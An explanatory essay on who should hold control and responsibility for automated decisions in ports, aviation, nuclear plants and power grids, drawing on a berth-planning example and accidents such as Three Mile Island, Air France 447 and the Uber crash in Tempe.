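# Human operators' responsibility and control over automated decisions in operational systems

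## What are operators, builders and overrides?

An automated decision is a choice that software makes, or proposes to a person, in running a physical operation, such as which berth a ship takes, which generator starts up, or how many loaves a shop orders. Ports, power grids, airlines, warehouses, shops and hospitals all rely on such software to some degree, and often a different company wrote it. This raises the questions of who should have the last word on a decision and who should answer for it when it goes badly. One view is that the people who run the system day to day should have both the last word and the responsibility, rather than those who built it, even when they act against the software's advice. The terms used to discuss this view are easy to confuse, mostly because of the word "operator", so a single example helps to clarify them.

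### A late ship

Suppose a container port learns at 3 a.m. that a ship due at 6 a.m. is now expected at 2 p.m. The port has set aside four cranes and their crews for the morning, trucks are coming to collect the containers, and another ship is due at the same berth (the place where a ship ties up) at noon. Software uses the new arrival time to make a new plan for berths, cranes and crews. Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh, the founder of 1001, a Gulf company that sells AI systems to ports and airports, gave Arab News a similar example. In his example, one delayed vessel disrupts berths, cranes, crews, trucks and trains, and an AI system can take the whole operation into account at once.

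The builder, or vendor, is the company that designs, supplies and updates the software. The operating organisation is the port company that uses it to run the terminal. The front-line operator is the berth planner on the night shift, who sees the new plan and has to respond to it. At Klaipeda Container Terminal in Lithuania, according to PortNews' *Klaipeda Container Terminal expands Portchain tie-up with Quay rollout* (2026), the builder is the Danish firm Portchain, the operating organisation is the terminal, and the front-line operators are the engineering and operations staff who will share the planning screen.

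These roles sometimes overlap. At Port Houston, the dockworkers' union worked with the port and the builder, Kaleris (2026), to map how work should flow around new software for yard cranes, so front-line workers contributed to the design. Some operating organisations build their own tools. These systems are not rare. PortNews' *Only 4% of port-sector respondents can prove earnings gains from AI* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 103 port-sector experts, of whom 44% had moved past early testing and were scaling AI up or had gone further.

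### From data to log

The decision starts with data from shipping agents, who send the port each vessel's expected arrival, its draught (how deep it sits in the water) and the number of containers to move, and from the terminal's own systems, which supply the state of berths and cranes. An error in this data can undermine every later step, so ports put effort into forecasting arrivals. PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI* (2026) reports that a system using ships' positions and speeds cut the average error on one approach to the South Korean port from 18.8 minutes to 4.5.

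Planning software then recommends a plan by searching, among those that break no rule, for one that scores well on some measure. *Mathematical Programming-Driven Daily Berth Planning in Xiamen Port* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides a day into half-hour steps and tries to minimise the total delay in berthing. Its rules cover the depth of water at each state of the tide, the gap between neighbouring ships, the bollards that hold the mooring lines, and the cranes, which run along the quay and cannot pass one another. People also choose the measure. *SGICT Builds an Optimization-Based System for Daily Berth Planning* (Ding, Jia and colleagues, 2016) describes a Shanghai terminal where managers put punctual departures first, an even workload for the cranes second, and short trips between ship and container stack last. A different order would give a different "best"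 plan, so the operating organisation shapes the night's decision before any planner looks at it.

Someone then decides whether to approve the plan. In Xiamen, planners and managers revise the software's output before the terminal issues it. The port authority and the shipping companies then arrange their own work around the issued plan, and later changes cost money.

During execution in Shanghai, the crane schedules follow from the berth plan and determine where each container goes on the ship. The terminal's system then sends the resulting tasks to cranes and trailers in real time. A berth chosen at 3 a.m. leads to several hundred small movements by the afternoon.

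The last step is the log. Abu-Ghazaleh told Arab News that his company's platform logs every action and that people can reverse it. Some actions in a port are hard to reverse, however. Zhen and colleagues point out that a ship is hard to move once it has berthed. Logs are useful for planning as well as for investigating accidents. The Shanghai terminal archives its operating data every few weeks, and a statistics tool uses the archive to estimate how quickly cranes handle each vessel. Those estimates feed into later plans. But if a log records only what happened, nobody can tell afterwards whether a person or the software chose it. The log also needs to include the system's recommendation and, where the action differed from it, the override reason, meaning the operator's explanation of why the system's decision was wrong or unsuitable in that case.

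### Where a person can step in

Suppose the software proposes Berth 2 for the late ship. The planner knows that a vessel damaged the fenders (the buffers between hull and quay) there yesterday and that nobody has entered the damage in the maintenance record. This is private information, meaning something relevant that the operator knows and the system does not. It can also be long-standing knowledge. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, points out in Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports* that experienced staff know safety criteria that they rarely write down, such as which vessels should never lie beside a ship with hazardous cargo.

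Planners can intervene at several stages. Before the software runs, the Xiamen system lets them set a ship's priority, specify its berth or mark a berth as closed. Afterwards, they can drag a ship along a chart or type in a new value, and the system checks the result and flags errors. Once the plan is under way, Shanghai's planners can rerun the optimiser on updated data if a crane breaks down or an arrival time turns out to be wrong.

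Only some of these are overrides, which are human decisions that replace, change or block what the system recommended or was about to do. The planner overrides the software by dragging the late ship from Berth 2 to Berth 5, but not by entering the fender damage and letting the software plan again, because the software then produces a new answer from the corrected data. Park sensibly proposes that ports track how often staff override AI recommendations, but this count misses the planner who fixes a ship's berth before the software has recommended anything.

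When a planner moves one ship by hand, the rest of the plan is still based on that ship being at Berth 2. The usual solution is to pin the new choice. *7 ways to fail your optimization project* (De Smet, 2016) explains how this works in OptaPlanner, the open-source planning engine whose development De Smet led. The user locks an item, a yes-or-no check marks it as immovable, and the engine must plan everything else around it. So the planner pins the late ship to Berth 5, and the software reassigns the cranes, crews and other ships to suit.

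A pin normally cannot improve a plan's score by the software's own measure. Let X be the set of plans that break no rule, and let f(x) be the score of a plan x, such as total hours of delay, where lower is better. Without the pin, the software looks for the plan in X with the lowest f(x). With the pin, it looks only at the plans in X that put the late ship at Berth 5. The best of these cannot score better than the best plan in X, because it is also in X. Real planning software takes short cuts and can miss the best plan, so a pin can sometimes lead to a better score. Otherwise, a pin improves matters only where the data or the measure leave something out, such as the fender record missing here.

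A replan can also do damage by changing too much, because crews have already planned their day around the old schedule. A marginally cheaper plan that reschedules all of them may not be worth the disruption. De Smet recommends adding a penalty for every item moved from its place in the old plan, so that the system chooses a slightly more expensive plan if it leaves most people's schedules unchanged.

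### How much the software does by itself

The same software can be used with different degrees of human control. It may only advise, so the screen shows Berth 2 and the planner decides whether to make the change. It may act after approval, when the planner clicks once to send the orders to cranes and crews. It may act unless vetoed, sending the orders at 3.15 a.m. if the planner has not stopped them. Or it may act alone, and the planner learns of the new berth from the log. These arrangements can be told apart by what happens when the planner is away dealing with a jammed gate. The old plan stands if the software needs approval, but the ship is moved if the software acts unless vetoed.

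Park's imagined port belongs among the advisers, since "the planner still makes the call". Qingdao in China is close to the other end of the range. People's Daily's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* describes a Berth Planning Agent, in operation since November 2025, that produces a berthing plan within seconds and sends instructions directly to port equipment. Planners used to combine 132 variables by hand. The port puts the agent's accuracy at around 80% but doesn't explain what counts as accurate or who deals with the cases it gets wrong.

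A system's autonomy boundary separates what it may do alone from what needs a person's approval. One port can draw the boundary differently for different tasks, letting software dispatch trailers unaided while a planner approves every change of berth. Abu-Ghazaleh, speaking as a builder, says of customers, "It is their operation, so the boundary is theirs to draw."

Scales of this sort go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. It described ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that acts on its own. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never intended as guidance for designers. Many people have since used them that way. *TrustX Agent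 Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the ten levels to the levels of driving automation and then to recent scales for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so even a very capable system can be required to ask before each step. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale, where more automation has to mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants both to be high. Pinning is a fair example, since the software computes the entire plan and the planner can still lock any part of it in place.

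People may not act as these labels describe. If a planner approves every plan in two seconds, a system labelled "acts after approval" in effect "acts alone", even though nobody decided that it should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and people are generally poor at monitoring automation that usually works. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy, where the software does little unless the user asks.

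### Authority, control, responsibility and liability

People often use authority, control, responsibility and liability interchangeably in everyday speech. Authority is the recognised right to make or change a decision. Control is the practical ability to do so in time and with enough information to do it well. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. One party often holds all four, in which case the distinctions matter little. They were split between different parties when the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021 and blocked the Suez Canal for six days.

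Ships in the canal take on pilots, local specialists who guide them through. Marine Link's *Ever Given* (2023) summarises the investigation by Panama, where the ship was registered. At about 7.38 a.m., in strong wind, the ship began to swing towards the starboard bank. The pilots gave the rudder and engine orders and conferred in Arabic, so the bridge crew could not assess the danger. The captain intervened, telling the helmsman to keep to the middle of the channel, but this had no effect. At 7.41 the ship struck the bank at about 12 knots.

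The captain had authority throughout. The investigators concluded that under the canal's regulations the captain is always in command and pilots only advise. The pilots had most of the control, so far as anyone had it in those three minutes. Responsibility, like authority, was the captain's. Maamoon and Marouny explain in *Groundings in the Suez Canal Law and Liability* that the canal's rules make the captain solely responsible for accidents arising from the ship's navigation or handling. For liability, they cite Egyptian maritime law, which makes the ship's operator, a company, solely liable for damage that a pilot's faults cause to third parties.

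This case involved no planning software, but the pilots' position resembles that of a system whose "advice" the crew carries out at once. Ships do not require this division of roles. The Panama Canal faced much the same problem as the canal in this case, but its regulations at the time gave the pilot control of the vessel's navigation and movement, as Marine Link (2013) reported.

At the imaginary port, the planner may have the authority to refuse Berth 2 but lack control if the orders go out before anyone can check the fenders. The planner's manager may demand an explanation the next day, and the port company may have to pay for the dented hull.

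### A person or an organisation

In Egyptian maritime law, the "operator" is a company. When Abu-Ghazaleh tells Arab News that "the operator" decides how much autonomy a system has, he means the customer, a port or an airport. In its announcement about Houston, Kaleris uses the word for both staff whose work has become simpler and the firms that run terminals. Feng and colleagues use it for a user who directs everything an AI agent does, and by their definition that user can be another AI.

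The ambiguity of "operator" is harmless in most conversations, but after an accident it affects which facts an inquiry into "operator error" examines. If the operator is the planner, the inquiry is about one click at three in the morning, whereas if it is the port company, the inquiry covers why a single planner worked the night shift, how many minutes the procedure allowed for checking a plan, and why news of the broken fenders never reached the maintenance record. A contract may state that "the operator remains responsible for all final decisions". The builder's lawyers will have meant the port company, but once the hull is dented, the port company's managers can still read "the operator" as the planner.

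## Why should operators hold control and ultimate responsibility?

A contract that leaves "the operator" responsible for all final decisions follows a pattern that aviation set long before ports bought planning software. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), NASA researcher Charles Billings worked out what that pattern requires. The newest airliners at the time could fly most of a route automatically. Their safety record was good, with one fatal accident in about ten years for the Boeing 757 and 767 together, but a new kind of accident had appeared. In some cases, the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe at that moment. In others, a warning device failed after crews had come to depend on it.

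### From responsibility to command

Billings assumed that pilots would remain ultimately responsible for the safety of their flights, and inferred that they must be in command. To command effectively, they must be involved in the flight, which requires information about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which they can do only if it behaves predictably. Billings added that the automation should also monitor the pilots, since people fail too, and that each needs information about the other's goals.

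He called the starting point axiomatic in civil aviation and did not argue for it. Concluding that pilots must have control because they are responsible also requires a moral premise, that nobody should answer for what they cannot affect. A law that made pilots answer for flights that software controlled from start to finish would be unfair but not contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls a close relative of this premise the "Control Principle": we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control.

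But the same premise also implies that pilots who have no control should not be responsible. An airline that finds its crews cannot intervene in time could give them back control or stop holding them responsible, and the premise supports neither choice over the other. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) choose control, reasoning that users are responsible for a system's outputs and so must be able to take full control of it. They developed their heuristics through a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners. This process improved the wording and showed whether designers could apply the heuristics, but not whether the resulting systems were safer.

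The premise must also be specific about what a person could have affected. Suppose the planner was asleep when the orders for Berth 2 went out, but nobody could have stopped them in time. Her manager can fairly blame her for sleeping, but not for the dented hull, because staying awake would not have prevented the damage. A person can also affect an outcome without being in command, as when a planner can stop an order but her manager can overrule her. Responsibility implies command only if "ultimate" responsibility means that nobody else's decision can replace one's own.

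People often break the Control Principle. Two planners may approve a plan after the same two-second glance, and the one whose ship meets the broken fender will get most of the blame. This gives front-line operators a practical reason to want control, since they may well be blamed whether or not they have it.

The argument that operators must be involved to be in command depends on how human attention works. Billings pointed to a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot was working at its limits after an engine failure. Several instruments showed this clearly, but the crew missed them. He thought crews in such accidents had become too remote from the details of the flight. In his view, managing the automation counts as involvement, just as steering does, so long as the tasks are real. Involvement requires information almost by definition, though Billings warned that too much information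 can be at least as dangerous as too little.

Operators need to monitor automation only because it fails. Billings conceded that if a system were perfectly dependable, there might be no need to tell the pilot what it was doing. He thought perfection impossible, which is a safe assumption for now. As systems improve, monitoring becomes less necessary, but pilots also become less skilled, because a pilot who meets a failure once in a career will be badly prepared for it.

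Predictability matters because a person monitoring a system compares what it does with what it should do. On some high-performance aircraft, the function that levels off at a chosen altitude approached that altitude so fast that pilots doubted it would stop. They intervened to slow the climb, which switched off a function that had been working properly and caused the failure they were trying to prevent. A berth planner does not need to predict a plan that she can check before it takes effect, so Billings's demand for predictability is much weaker when a person has twenty minutes to review the output than when the machine acts at once.

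### Situations nobody planned for

Billings's second argument does not depend on the assumption about responsibility. Designers cannot foresee everything, he argued, so somebody has to be able to cope when events depart from the design. He cited two accidents from 1989, an engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 near Sioux City and a cargo door failure on a United 747. At Sioux City the crew lost all hydraulic control and steered with engine thrust, and most people aboard survived.

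The same thinking made Billings wary of limits that pilots cannot exceed. One crew had to bank a wide-body airliner abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Other pilots had exceeded the legal limits on the forces an aircraft may undergo, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Billings argued that a hard limit in the software would have prevented those manoeuvres, leaving pilots responsible for safety but unable to ensure it. These cases support his argument, but they do not include the flights on which a hard limit would have stopped a tired pilot from stalling.

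Billings held that people can respond to new situations, while computers can do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. That was true in 1991, but today's AI systems can reason about many problems nobody prepared them for, so the case for human control can no longer rest on people being generally better at reasoning. It can still rest on operators knowing things the software doesn't. Even software that reasons very well will send the ship to Berth 2 if the fender damage is recorded only in the planner's memory. This narrower argument is strong at a port with patchy records but weak at one where every fender has a sensor. It also supports operator control only where the operator has such private information, and it doesn't show that the operator should be ultimately responsible, since someone could hold that control while someone else answers for the outcome.

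Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said in a 2026 conference talk that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with it quietly (Aerospace America, 2026). In just over half of accidents, she said, pilots cannot resolve a technical failure. People who want more automation often cite pilot error, and she replied that pilots are involved in 100% of accidents because they are on the aeroplane.

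Suppose that roughly one flight in a million ends in an accident. Two million flights would then produce about 400,000 malfunctions and, on average, about one accident in which pilots failed to resolve a malfunction. Pilots do not deserve all the credit for this, however. Aircraft carry spare systems, many malfunctions are trivial, and the MD-11, an airliner that was entering service when Billings was writing, could already reconfigure some of its own systems after a failure. The figures show that pilots routinely handle malfunctions, but not how many of those malfunctions would have led to accidents without them.

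Billings argued that designers who want automation to bypass operators should first have to prove conclusively that it has no inadequacies the operators would need to make up for. No designer could meet this standard, and nobody applies it to pilots, whose errors Billings called the dominant cause of aircraft accidents. It would be fairer to compare how often things go wrong with and without operators in control.

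### Someone has to answer

Pritchett's talk also distinguished authority from responsibility. A pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back. "But the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome," she said.

One reason is that software cannot be held accountable. Investigators can read its log, but it cannot lose a licence. A person or an organisation must therefore be responsible, and that could be the software's builder or the operator. The usual reason for choosing the operator is that the person on the spot can see the weather and traffic, can stop the operation, and is the one others know to ask. A ship's captain calling the port at three in the morning, for example, needs an answer from one person there and should not have to consult the software company.

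US aviation law gives responsibility and authority to the same person. Under section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one. Acting first and explaining later is a sensible order for any override under time pressure.

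Speciale and Venhuizen point out in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often do not settle who the pilot in command is when more than one pilot is in the cockpit. Section 91.3 gives the pilot in command authority, but whether that pilot has control depends on the design of the aircraft. Pritchett noted that the law applies even to a remote pilot, who may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft.

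Pritchett drew this distinction to criticise present designs. She thinks they let the automation act freely, while a person has to watch it, notice subtle problems and take over at once, often in situations that person rarely practises. She cited a 1951 US National Research Council report on how bad people are at such monitoring. Someone in that position can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. Pritchett wants automation that reports what it is doing, detects when it is near its limits and signals when it needs help. The rule that responsibility stays with the pilot is therefore a reason for designers to improve the automation.

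Answering for a decision also means being able to explain it, so Billings wanted pilots to be able to get a justification for the automation's actions on request, in terms that made sense to them. MD-11 crews who had time could call up a diagram showing how the aircraft had responded to a fault. A pilot who must swerve to avoid a collision does not have time, so the explanation has to come earlier, through training or an advance warning such as the traffic alerts that come before an instruction to climb or descend. Our berth planner has more time, but she cannot explain why the ship went to Berth 2 if the software gave her only a berth number. Anyone who wants operators to answer for decisions therefore has to ask builders for software that gives reasons as well as recommendations.

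### The owner's right to decide

Abu-Ghazaleh told Arab News in October 2026 that he leaves the autonomy boundary to the customer because the customer owns the operation. That reason would hold even if the builder's engineers knew more about safety than anyone at the port.

There is a good case for operators holding control and ultimate responsibility. The port company pays for the cranes, employs the planners and loses business when ships wait. It may prefer to tactfully disappoint one shipping line rather than pay three crews overtime. If the system's builder decided this instead, it would be making a commercial choice with the port company's money. Abu-Ghazaleh described 1001's system as weighing options against rules, safety requirements and parameters that the customer defines, which fits this view.

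The argument from ownership does not cover decisions that could harm other people. Ship crews, truck drivers and neighbours do not own the port, and its owner has no special right to decide how much risk they should bear. Yuri Misnik, the chief technology officer of the ride-hailing company inDrive, told the same newspaper that his company automates what is routine or easily reversed and keeps human judgement for anything that could affect a person's livelihood or safety. He also thinks that anyone the platform bans deserves an explanation and a chance to be heard. An owner could choose to follow Misnik's rule, but ownership gives it no reason to do so.

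Ownership does not help the planner either, because it gives authority to the port company, which might use it to forbid her from changing any plan. Section 91.3, by contrast, gives final authority over an airliner in flight to the pilot in command, who rarely owns it. So two people could both defend "operator control", one on grounds of ownership and the other on Billings's grounds, but disagree about who may move the ship.

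Abu-Ghazaleh also has something to gain from this position. His customers' managers are more likely to buy a system that leaves them in charge. If the system later does damage while acting alone, the builder can point out that the customer authorised it to do so, however the law treats that authorisation. These incentives are a reason to examine what customers can actually decide, though they do not make the argument wrong. The builder determines which settings exist, their defaults and what the system treats as an exception. Abu-Ghazaleh said that execution can be automated where the platform "has proven itself", and the builder will usually hold much of the evidence on that. A port that chooses among three settings based on the builder's own test results has only a limited say in where its boundary lies.

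### Nuclear plants and power grids

In nuclear safety, responsibility belongs to an organisation more often than to a person at the controls. Under the first of the International Atomic Energy Agency's ten safety principles, prime responsibility for safety rests with the person or organisation responsible for the facility, normally the licence holder. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the facility's whole lifetime and cannot delegate it. An operator without a licence is still responsible, because the responsibility comes from running the facility.

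The IAEA also says the licensee must train its staff, set procedures that keep the plant safe under all conditions, and verify that the design is appropriate and the equipment good enough. Where safety depends on people taking action, an assessment must first show that the arrangements for that action are robust. This last requirement would be demanding for ports, because a company could not write "the planner will catch any errors" into its safety case without showing that planners have the time and information to do so, and that they do it habitually.

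TOP-001, the North American reliability standard for transmission operations, requires each transmission operator, meaning the company, to keep its part of the power grid reliable by acting itself or instructing others. The companies it instructs must comply unless this is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. The company's control-room staff exercise that authority minute by minute. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, accordingly presents machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments.

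But control room operators do not approve every action. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, before anyone could read the alarm. The grid company controls them in advance, by choosing their settings and testing them. Billings accepted this exception in aircraft, saying that automation must do tasks that are too fast for people. On the principle that nobody should answer for what they cannot affect, the company can reasonably bear responsibility for what the relays do, but the person on shift cannot.

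### The case for the builder

The arguments so far all have the weakness of starting when the system is already running, after the builder has made many of the decisions that matter. The builder has decided what happens when data is missing and what the software can measure, which limits the goals it can be given, even if the customer sets the priorities among those measures. Billings gave the example of engine controllers that pilots could not switch off and that cut an engine to idle when it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. It is hard to call the pilot "ultimately responsible" for an engine that idles in this way.

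Builders also learn about failures that no single customer can recognise. If 200 ports each use the same software for 50 berth decisions a day, a fault that spoils one decision in 10,000 will occur about once a day across all of them, but only about once every 200 days at each port, where staff may dismiss it as a one-off. If reports reach the builder, it can find the pattern within weeks. It can then correct every copy of the software, whereas the alternative is to teach thousands of planners to watch for an error that most of them have never seen.

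In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the plane's software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the case as a reason for automation to defer to people, but it supports holding the builder responsible at least as strongly. The pilots had formal authority throughout, and that did not prevent the crashes. Boeing had decided what the software would do, and only Boeing could rewrite it for the whole fleet.

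I think the builder argument is right about builders' responsibilities and fails only if it is meant to excuse operators. How responsible someone is depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have changed, so one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. Repair costs are different because they are a fixed sum. If a dented hull costs $100,000 to repair and the builder pays $60,000, the port has only $40,000 left to pay. But if the port company knew about the broken fenders and left the berth open, it was just as careless even if the builder had ignored a fault in the software.

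Another party's conduct can still reduce the planner's responsibility by limiting what she knows or controls. For example, a builder may hide a fault she needed to know about, or software may lock her out. She is then less responsible because she lacks knowledge or control, and her responsibility would be reduced just as much if lightning had knocked out her screen.

Responsibilities for nuclear safety already overlap. The IAEA gives the licensee prime responsibility and says in the same paragraph that designers, manufacturers and constructors also have responsibilities. The foreword to its *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) adds that each member state bears full responsibility for the safety of its nuclear facilities and that nobody can relieve it of this. These statements can all be true only if "prime" and "full" do not refer to shares of one total.

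When several parties share responsibility, each may assume that another is doing the checking. This is the best reason to say that the operating organisation holds "ultimate" responsibility. The word can mean a duty to make sure that somebody has done each check, and to stop the system if nobody has, rather than the largest share of blame. The licensee's duty to verify the design is an example. A port can take on the same duty only if the software's builder tells it what the software optimises, how it has failed elsewhere and what changed in the last update.

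## What happens when operators are responsible but lack real control?

A port company can make its planner responsible for stopping a faulty system without giving her any means to do so. She then takes the blame for bad plans without gaining any power over them. This is the main objection to operator responsibility, and it applies most to front-line operators, who are usually closest to an accident and least able to change the system that led to it.

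*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which people must answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think are necessary. Whatever they choose, someone who knows the outcome can call it a mistake.

### Wrong either way

One example comes from Hirschhorn's 1993 study of a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator encouraged plant managers to write detailed procedures, and managers at this plant told staff to follow every one to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Technicians could be faulted for departing from an inadequate procedure, or for following it if the job went badly. Waiting for permission to deviate slowed the work, and correcting a procedure was cumbersome. Staff coped through a "covert work system",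 which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Managers who insist on strict compliance may therefore never find out which of their procedures are wrong.

Software can create the same problem even if it only gives advice. Woods and colleagues discuss expert systems, early AI programs that prompted the operator for data and used it to reach a diagnosis. The machine solved the problem, but the operator was still responsible for the result. Our berth planner could end up in the same position. She would look stubborn if she rejected Berth 2 and it turned out to have been fine, or careless if she accepted it and the fenders failed. Even if she is right to distrust the software, she may be blamed if her own plan goes badly.

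The two cases that Woods and colleagues describe as a loss of authority needed different remedies. The nuclear technicians lacked permission to act, which their managers could have given them in a memo. The expert system's users had permission but little control, and giving them more would have meant redesigning the software. Part of the bind also comes from judging people by results. A port could remove that part by judging the planner only on whether her choice was reasonable given what she knew at 3.15 a.m.

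### Three Mile Island

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens after an accident to operators who are responsible but lack real control. The term compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology's reputation rather than a driver. Elish's earliest case is the accident that led to the nuclear plant's strict procedures.

The reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, had two water circuits. One carried heat from the core to the other, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the steam circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a routine test two days earlier had left valves closed on the backup supply, and nobody had noticed. A relief valve then opened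 to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained away.

The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no direct reading of how much cooling water remained. They had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

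Shutting off the pumps was an override, and it made the accident much worse. A local journalist, Mike Gray, later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident but points out that they acted on false information. They had the authority and the switches to stop the pumps, but not the information that real control requires. If Gray was right, the accident seems to support giving humans less control, since a system that locked the operators out would have prevented this mistake. A gauge that showed the water level might also have prevented it.

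Other people had made decisions that mattered as much. Managers knew the filters had been causing trouble for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save time and money. Even so, two weeks after the accident the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was primarily to blame. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

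### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers normally prevent pilots from causing a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot could not work and the stall protection switched off, so the pilots had to take manual control just as they lost that protection.

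One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, perhaps by instinct. A stall warning sounded within seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down to regain speed, but he kept pulling up. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees. The aircraft would stall at 10 degrees, and the angle rose to 23. The other pilot tried to take over, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Neither knew this was happening, because the controls didn't let either pilot feel the other's movements.

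At 41 degrees, the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Elish accepts that these pilots had enough information to react, and recovery was still easy in principle more than a minute after the trouble began. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, while American news reports led with the pilots' role.

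Elish traces some of this to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed. A port could create the same effect with a contract under which the software counts as working whenever it displays a plan ten minutes before sending the orders.

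### The test car in Tempe

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It displayed an error message that suggested no dose had been delivered, so technicians delivered more. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to become "crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. She studied a few famous cases, mostly through American news coverage. They illustrate how the wrong person can be blamed, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

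Her most recent case fits that timing. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, who was meant to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Within days, a newspaper reported that the local police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might be charged.

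Federal investigators published their preliminary report two months after the crash. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites the expectation that this system would have stopped the car in time had it been on. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the driver was watching a television show on her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for a design that did too little to ensure she was watching the road.

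Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

Unlike someone whose controls have failed, this driver could have braked, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching. The objection is that only she faced a criminal charge, although Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's braking and depend on one person's unbroken attention. Google's engineers had already concluded by 2016 that they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult moments, and they changed the direction of their programme.

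### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated problems like the Air France pilots' confusion and the Uber driver's inattention in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In the industrial plants she mainly wrote about, this meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

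Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a novice. Takeovers also usually happen because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would never have the experience of running a plant by hand that the automated plants of her day relied on.

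Suppose the port's planner works 200 nights a year and used to draw up every plan herself. If the software now draws up the plans on 98% of those nights, she makes four a year, all on nights when a crane has broken down or the data makes no sense.

An operator taking over from automation also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that chance, and must either act on very little information or lose time finding out more.

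Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to log readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

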